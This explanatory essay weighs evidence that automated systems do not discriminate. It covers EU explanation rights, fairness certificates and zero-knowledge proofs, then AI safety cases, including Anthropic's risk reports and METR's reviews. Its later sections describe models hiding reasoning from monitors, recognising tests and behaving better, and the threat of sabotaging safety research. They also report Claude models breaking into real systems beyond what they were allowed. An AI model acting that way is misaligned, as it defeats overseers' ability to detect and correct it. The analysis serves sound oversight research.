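Written reasons are more useful as evidence when the task is too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that fewer tasks now meet this condition. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

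The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models omit things unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

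Deciding on a two-page loan application probably requires much less reasoning than 40 minutes of competition mathematics. If a model can make the decision without writing anything, the text it does write may have little influence on the result. The lender could not rule this out by showing that the text is sensible.

### The explanation owed to a refused customer

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice defined what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It told her only that it had given certain social and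 demographic data "equal weighting".

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling a customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

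If the company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law could not impose a general rule excluding such information. This is more useful to a claimant than the rulings on Workday's customer data and bias tests, though the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect the person. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. The legal scholar Grozdanovski argues that job applicants may find the AI Act right easier to use, but that neither law guarantees automatic disclosure.

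An attribution chart fits the Court's standard badly. It may be concise, but if it credits race with zero, the applicant who scored 590 would not learn from it how the lender's model treated her data. She would learn this from a statement that she would have scored 610 as a member of group A. The lender might prefer to tell her only that a better postcode or a higher income would have helped. But if it used race or sex as data, she has a good argument that the explanation should also cover how a change in that trait would have affected her score.

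Such an explanation could help to rebut a presumption of direct discrimination, but it should not be enough alone. It is meant to let the customer understand and contest the decision, and it is still the accused company's own account. Even an accurate statement that changing her recorded sex would have made no difference does not show whether the model used proxies for sex. If the presumption is of indirect discrimination, an explanation that attributes the decision to her postcode may confirm the practice she is challenging.

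To allow a proper check, the expert appointed by the Viennese court had asked for the data processed about CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require Dun & Bradstreet to give all of this to CK, but it held that other customers' data and trade secrets must go to the court or authority if the explanation involves them. With the requested material, an expert could change CK's recorded sex and recalculate her score, then test whether the formula reproduces the scores other customers received.

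## Mathematical guarantees and cryptographic certificates of fairness

A lender can prove some claims about its model without sampling applicants or asking anyone to trust an explanation. The simplest proof applies to a model that never receives an applicant's sex. Such a model computes her score, f(x), from her other details, x, so changing her recorded sex cannot change the score. The proof does not cover proxies for sex among those other details, which is why *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) dismisses deletion as a remedy.

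A lender that keeps sex as an input has more to prove. Computer scientists call the property individual fairness, and Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define it at two levels. For one applicant, it requires

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every value s′ of the trait

and for the whole model it requires the same for every possible x. The second version sounds far stronger than deletion, but it is equivalent. If sex never changes any decision, the lender could record everybody as a woman and make the same decisions, so it might as well have no field for sex. To prove more than the one-line theorem, the lender must let other inputs change along with the trait, and somebody has to decide which changes to permit.

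### A certificate for one applicant

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and uses a linear model, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 500 + 3 × income − 2 × debt − 15 (if a woman)

A woman who earns €45,000 and owes €5,000 scores 610. A man with the same finances would score 625, so she would get the loan whichever sex the lender recorded. Now let her income and debt vary too. The shortest distance from her details to the pass mark is

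(score − 600) / √(3² + 2²)

which is 2.8 if the lender records her as a woman and 6.9 if it records her as a man. The smaller number is her certificate. Any man or woman whose income and debt lie within a straight-line distance of €2,700 from hers would get the same decision.

The certificate is correct because this applicant has points to spare, but the model still deducts 15 points from every woman. A woman who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000 scores 595 and is refused, while a man with the same income and debt would score 610. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, the deduction would cost the first woman money too. A court that asks whether sex played any part at all, as Dutch practice requires, would care about the deduction even in her case.

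No useful model can have a certificate of this kind for every applicant. If income and debt vary continuously and every applicant gets the same decision as those with nearly the same income and debt, the decision never changes, so the lender approves everyone or refuses everyone. Some people near the pass mark therefore cannot get a certificate. A missing certificate is weak evidence of discrimination, because it may only mean that a slightly larger debt would have led to a refusal.

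### From linear models to neural networks

Many neural networks are built from neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) states that complete verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

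Faster tools compute only bounds on the network's possible outputs. Suppose one neuron adds 20 points for women and another always subtracts the same 20. Sex has no net effect, but a tool that bounds each neuron separately has to allow for a swing of 20 points in either direction. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines and carries those lines back through the network, which preserves many such cancellations but not all. The early verifiers in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) already had this limitation. They could fail to certify a fair model, though they never certified a biased one.

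Biswas (2022), in *Fairify*, tried to verify that 25 existing networks were fair for all possible inputs. Zhang and Sun report that the tool proved 19 unfair, verified none and could not decide on the other six. They propose starting with a network whose weights are so close to zero that a verifier can easily certify it as fair, then training it with updates that they prove preserve fairness. A lender could get the same guarantee about a protected field by deleting that field from the model's inputs.

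Certificates for individuals are easier to get. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tested two small networks that predict income from American census records. When only the sensitive field could change, it certified the networks as fair for 87% and 89% of the people tested. The paper calls this counterfactual fairness, although the test holds all other inputs fixed. When the other inputs could also move by up to 0.10, the figures fell to 27% and 22%, and the time per person for the network with 50 hidden neurons rose from 0.7 to 99 seconds. The tool does not yet handle attention, the central mechanism in most language models.

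A text such as a résumé has no single field for race, and faster computers will not solve that problem. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, running a résumé under 120 listed names proves that none of them changes its result, but this proof misses whatever any other name test would miss. Zhong and colleagues instead certify small text classifiers against any sufficiently small shift in their numerical input. An employer relying on such a certificate would have to show which rewordings cause a shift small enough to be covered.

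### How FairProof certifies a secret model

A lender can run a verifier on its own model, but a customer cannot check the result without the weights, which lenders want to keep secret. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The procedure has five steps:

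1. Before it offers the model to customers, the lender publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the weights but that the lender cannot later match to different ones.
2. A customer submits her details, and the lender computes its decision.
3. The lender computes her certificate. It starts in the region of the input space that contains her details, finds the nearest wall of that region and crosses into the next. It continues in order of distance until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each value of the trait and keeps the smallest distance.
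4. The lender generates a proof that it did all of this correctly, and that both the decision and the certificate came from the committed weights.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Much of the checking in such systems concerns large multiplications. If the lender claims that two tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. A false claim almost never passes this check, because the lender cannot predict r and so cannot make its errors cancel. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to disguised numbers.

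To save time, the lender measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall instead of to the wall itself. The plane is never farther away than the wall, so this shortcut may understate the customer's distance from a different decision but cannot overstate it. The proof leaks one fact about the model, the number of walls the search crossed.

Yadav and colleagues list steps that find a distance for each sex, but none that compares the two decisions. The woman who scored 595 is 1.4 from the pass mark as a woman and 2.8 as a man, so she would receive a certificate of 1.4 even though changing her recorded sex reverses the decision. A model that approved every man and refused every woman would receive an even larger certificate, because the decision never changes within either group. The lender could easily fix this by also proving that the two decisions match. Cryptography would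 not have exposed the omission, because it guarantees only that the lender followed the procedure.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard data sets, covering income, credit card default and German loans. The sensitive trait was sex in the first two and being a foreign worker in the third. The networks had two hidden layers with six to ten neurons in total. After some preparatory work, generating a proof took an average of 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per customer, and checking it took seconds.

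### Larger models since 2024

Later systems handle much larger networks, partly because they prove different properties. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) certifies that approval rates for two groups differ by no more than a stated amount among the company's actual customers. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to her query, so the company cannot later alter its records. The auditor then verifies a sample of the answers, and the size of that sample hardly depends on the number of customers.

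Zhang and colleagues avoid individual queries altogether. They calculate a bound on the gap between groups from the model's weights and population statistics, such as census figures. For logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, the bound is

gap ≤ ¼ |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on input i, δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δᵢ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. For one input with a weight of 1, averages 0.2 apart and people up to 2 from their group's average, the bound is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. This guarantees nothing, because a gap between probabilities cannot exceed 1. A weight of 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.105, but such a model barely responds to its input. Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds closely tracked measured fairness in experiments, so a bound may help to compare models even when it is too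 loose to serve as a guarantee. The bound also applies to average probabilities rather than decisions. If every man gets 0.51, every woman gets 0.49 and the pass mark is 0.5, all the men are approved and all the women are rejected, although the gap in probability is only 0.02.

Zhong and colleagues return to certificates for single inputs and use CROWN in place of the search through regions.

| Work | What the proof covers | Largest network | Time to prove |
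|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | One customer's certificate | About 130 parameters | 1.2–4.9 minutes per customer |
| Franzese and colleagues | Gap between groups of real customers | 42.5 million | About 10 seconds per query, offline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bound on the gap, from population statistics | 47 million | 343 seconds per model |
| Zhong and colleagues | Same decision for all inputs near one input | 2.9 million | 4–6 minutes per input |

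The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested classify handwritten digits. On the income model from *FairProof*, their system took 35 seconds, about half as long as *FairProof*'s own system. Their prototype leaves out the layer that hides the weights, but they expect that layer to add only modestly to the time. The prototype also proves its result for a version of the model with rounded numbers, and rounding shifted the income model's result by 12.6%.

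Cryptographers can now prove some facts about language models too, but not that the models are fair. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system takes 388 seconds to prove that one answer came from a particular model with 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs about training to models with 13 billion parameters. An employer could use the first kind of proof to show which model read a résumé, but would still need other evidence of how that model responds to race.

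### Certified representations

A lender can also transform its data before any model uses them, so that even a model built to discriminate would have little information about the protected trait. LEACE guarantees this only for linear classifiers. *FARE* (2022) aims for a certificate that covers any classifier trained on the transformed data.

An invented example shows how this is possible. A data provider replaces each person's record with one of three codes:

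| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 30% |

A lender that sees only the code must treat everyone with the same code alike, apart from chance. The worst it can do to women is to approve everyone with code 1 and refuse everyone with code 3, which produces a gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points however it treats code 2. In general, the largest possible gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. If there are as many men as women, nobody can correctly guess a person's sex from the code more than 55% of the time, even with a large neural network.

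The percentages come from a sample, so the certificate needs a margin. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a standard inequality raises the bound from 10 points to about 12.2 with 95% confidence. The margin assumes nothing about the shape of the population, which is one of the conditions *FARE* sets for a practical certificate, but it assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. If the lender starts advertising in another region, where women more often fall under code 3, the bound can fail without any change to the model. It also fails if the lender adds a postcode to the code. Even when the bound holds, the codes may discard details that would have shown a particular woman to be a safe borrower.

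### What a proof takes as given

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional. The premises concern matters that a court would want to examine for itself:

| Premise of the proof | What a court would ask |
|---|---|
| The list of traits and permitted changes is right | Did working hours, dialect or something else off the list stand in for the trait? |
| The definition of fairness is the relevant one | Does the law forbid any influence of the trait, or an unjustified gap between groups? |
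| The data represent the population | Do they resemble the people who actually applied? |
| The certified model is the one in use | Did this model, with these inputs, decide the complainant's case? |

The definition of fairness used in a proof determines which discrimination claims the proof can rebut. A certificate that men's and women's approval rates differ by only one percentage point would be strong evidence against indirect discrimination in approvals, because there would be little disadvantage to justify. It would not rebut a woman's claim that the model refused her because of her sex, since the model could favour other women just as often. A certificate for her own decision would be more relevant to that claim, but it would not show whether the loans go mostly to men.

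A company can also choose a population that favors its model. *Confidential-PROFITT*, an earlier system for decision trees, certifies that a company trained its model with a fair algorithm. Franzese and colleagues object that a dishonest company could supply easy training data on which the model looks fair. Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, add that any certificate based on a fixed data set can fail when the customers change. Auditing real queries addresses both objections for past customers, but not for future ones.

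Cryptography helps most with the last premise. A published commitment, together with a proof for each decision, establishes which version of a model refused a particular person without disclosing the weights, provided that all customers see the same commitment. Otherwise, a court would have to rely on logs and witnesses. Yadav and colleagues leave implementing the commitments to others.

The proof covers only the committed model, not the earlier steps that produced its inputs. Suppose a bank uses a separate program to rate each customer's "reliability", lowers the rating for women, and then passes it to a certified model that has no field for sex. Every proof about the certified model would still be valid. A court would have to investigate how the rating was produced to discover that women had been marked down.

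## Safety cases: proving that an AI system lacks a dangerous property

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It has to include a defense of its premises, whereas a cryptographic proof takes its premises as given and a court has to investigate them separately. AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models, arguing that a model will not act dangerously. This resembles a bank's claim that its model did not use race, because both are negative claims about a system whose reasons for acting nobody can read directly.

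### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case breaks a top claim, such as that an oil platform is safe enough to operate, into sub-claims. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results or engineering calculations, and a statement of the assumptions under which it holds. A critic can then attack one step without disputing the whole.

Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators of nuclear plants and military aircraft write them too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

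Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that it could but is trustworthy enough not to. They also discuss outside controls on the model and reliance on AI advisers. Inability is the easier argument while models are weak, but it no longer works once models are capable of causing a catastrophe.

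Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked out a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
The model does not make serious cyberattacks much easier
 ├─ The listed attacks cover the serious ones
 │      evidence: review by security experts
 ├─ Each test task is easier than the attack it stands for
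 │      evidence: comparison with real attacks
 └─ The model fails the test tasks
        evidence: test results
        assumption: the testers got its best performance
```

The underlying assumption is hard to check. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it held back. An auditor who looks for proxies and finds none has a similar problem.

### Anthropic's argument for low risk

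Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a first attempt at a safety case in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the company's released models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a much longer argument about the models the company had on 15 July, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

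One part of it concerns misalignment, roughly a model's tendency to act in ways that its developer or any reasonable person would reject. Anthropic considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. A model might, for example, sabotage safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code, or copy itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = probability that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

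It then adds up three kinds of misalignment. One is pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Another is context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and harm | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
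| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover enough of the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately building in misalignment is low.

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If they lack that ability, a long search that finds no serious misalignment is good evidence that there is little to find. Anthropic supports the claim with tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. It accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

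Invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose Claim 1 is 95% likely to be true. If it is true, the chance that dangerous misalignment exists is 1%, and nobody would prevent 10% of the resulting harm. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 80%, because a model that can evade oversight is harder both to detect and to stop. As a share of the full harm, the risk is

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.9%

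Nearly nine tenths of this comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give 1.95% × 13.5%, or about 0.26%, which is less than a third of the right answer.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has already escaped detection, so the company has probably not prevented its effects. He also rejects Claim 7, because a developer that lists eight dangers and answers each one has shown little about the dangers it did not think of. Similarly, an employer that tests its hiring model only by changing applicants' names has shown little about how the model responds to dialect.

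Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. It had previously rated the risk "very low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### METR's answer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.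 Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These findings are compatible because a model can have bad tendencies and still be too limited to cause a catastrophe. In safety case terms, METR accepted an inability argument but found the argument for trustworthiness unproven. A best guess is close to the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Under that standard, Anthropic would have won on the level of risk, but not if it had been required to prove that its models were not misaligned.

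Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

In an earlier review, of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR also agreed with the company's conclusion but rejected its evidence. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, relying partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. A respondent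 in a discrimination case who depended in this way on evidence from outside their own case would be unlikely to win.

Inability is also becoming harder to show. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its capabilities, so METR relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement has become harder still. A developer whose safety case relies on inability will need either harder tests or better evidence of trustworthiness.

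### Incidents that a search missed

Anthropic's argument assumes that someone would notice a model doing something seriously wrong. Events in 2026 tested that assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

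Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, and one of them contained the fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

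The second search is reassuring about incidents that leave a web address behind, but less so about misconduct that doesn't, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research. Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence in these incidents. This gives Claim 1 some support, though a search could hardly find misconduct that a model had hidden successfully.

In March 2026, METR (2026) was confident in the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. The fourth incident also weakens that reason, because an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January and nobody knew. METR's conclusion may still have been right, since the break-in happened during a test and was not a catastrophe. But a record of no known incidents is only as reliable as the search for them, and a long clean record also misled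 the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case.

### A past decision and future conduct

Anthropic's definition of misalignment resembles the distinction between encoding a trait and using it. A computation inside the model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and it influences or could plausibly influence the output. As with race in a chest X-ray model, the presence of information that plays no part in the output would not be enough to meet the definition. But the definition includes computations that nobody can observe, so the developer may have to argue about something that no outsider has seen.

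Discrimination cases and AI safety cases differ more in their evidence than in their definitions. A bank accused of discrimination has to account for decisions it has already made. If it has kept the model and the applicant's data, an expert can change the applicant's recorded sex and rerun the model. An AI developer has to predict what a model will do with requests that nobody has written yet, on computers the developer may not control. Mythos 5 might be safe as a coding assistant and dangerous with access to a bank's payment system, so a safety case proves very little unless it states where the model will be used and what it can access.

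A lender makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so even a small disparity will eventually show in its figures. An AI developer, however, cannot wait for a few catastrophes to estimate their rate. Ordinary statistical bounds do not help much either, because a system that passes 3,000 tests could still have a failure rate of about one in a thousand. Developers therefore look for smaller misconduct, such as deception in a test, and must argue that it would appear before anything worse.

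### When a model recognises the test

A credit model gives the same score for the same numbers, whether an auditor or a customer submitted them. A language model, however, may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers had planned that, but a language model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

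The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than those in Anthropic's August report. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests and sees no misconduct. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only about 40 of the results are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of misconduct rises from 0.3% to about 7%. Even that bound assumes that the 40 tests resemble real use.

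This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may behave the same either way. The 96% would also matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, because then it could not tell that apart from a test. To learn how reliable the tests are, a developer would have to compare the model's suspicion in both settings and check whether raising or lowering it changes the model's behavior.

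Anthropic argues in its August report that test recognition only partly weakens its alignment assessment, but lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than it believes. METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz adds that the weakness is greatest when a model is dangerous, which is the case that matters most. Such a model has a strong reason to behave differently in a test, while a harmless one has little. A clean result therefore distinguishes the two less reliably than the test's success rate suggests.

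In the hacking incidents, the models made the opposite error and mistook the real world for a test, after being told that nothing was real. This does not fully excuse them, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The model did acknowledge a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to conduct a cyberattack.

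### Legal substitutes for full proof

Lawmakers have tried to avoid requiring proof of a negative by letting courts presume part of the case, though not always in favour of the same side.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the Act's specific duties would have been presumed to have taken such care, though the state's attorney general could have tried to rebut the presumption. A deployer's duties included running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and reviewing the system every year. A company can do all of this and still use a model that discriminates, so the presumption concerned the company's conduct and did not establish whether the model had discriminated. Colorado's legislature repealed the Act in May 2026, before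 it applied, and no court tested the presumption.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court must presume the defect if the company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. A claimant therefore cannot rely on opacity alone, just as the union in Danfoss also needed its average pay figures.

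If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim under the directive, because it covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally. The woman whom a bank's model refused could not claim, because the directive does not count discrimination or purely financial loss on its own as damage. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses. A developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. A company would have reason to invoke it if no known test had revealed its model's dangerous tendency.

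The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have applied to fault-based claims and covered more kinds of harm, including discrimination in recruitment. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

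All of these rules apply to a company facing a lawsuit or investigation. None requires a developer to prove in advance that its model is safe, as an offshore operator must do for a platform.

### Should developers carry the burden?

The argument that won in Danfoss also applies here, because the developer has the model, the training records and the logs, and an outsider who had to prove danger would seldom succeed. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers have to rely on METR's account of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Compensation is also a poor substitute for proof in advance if the harm is too large for any company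 to pay for.

A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof matters as much as the burden. Let p be the probability that a model is safe, B the benefit of releasing it if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Release is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, that is, if p > H / (H + B)

If the harm of deploying a dangerous system equals the benefit of deploying a safe one, the probability that the system lacks the dangerous property has to exceed 50%, which is the civil standard of proof. If the harm is 999 times as large as the benefit, the probability has to exceed 99.9%. Safety evidence of the kind that METR reviewed is far too imprecise to establish a probability that high.

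Opponents can reply that such a standard amounts to a ban, because no developer could meet it with today's methods, and that a ban could harm people by depriving them of benefits such as medical treatments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. A model may also do well on published tests only because it was trained to. If so, a legal duty to prove safety would produce documents that depend on their writers' judgement.

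A heavy burden of proof could also discourage developers from being candid. Anthropic published weaknesses in its monitoring that it could have kept quiet, and Mowshowitz credits it for that, though he disputes much of its argument. If a regulator treated every admitted limitation as a failure of proof, the next developer would admit fewer. That risk is a reason to require disclosure and outside access along with the safety case, so that a vague document does worse than a frank one, but it does little to justify moving the burden to people who cannot see the evidence.

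Discrimination law offers a compromise, since respondents have to prove their case only after the complainant has shown facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. For AI, the trigger could be a level of capability. A developer would need only an inability argument below that level but would have to prove trustworthiness above it. Anthropic already uses capability thresholds for automated research, but it writes them itself and revised one in the same August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that adopted such a trigger would have to decide who measures capability.
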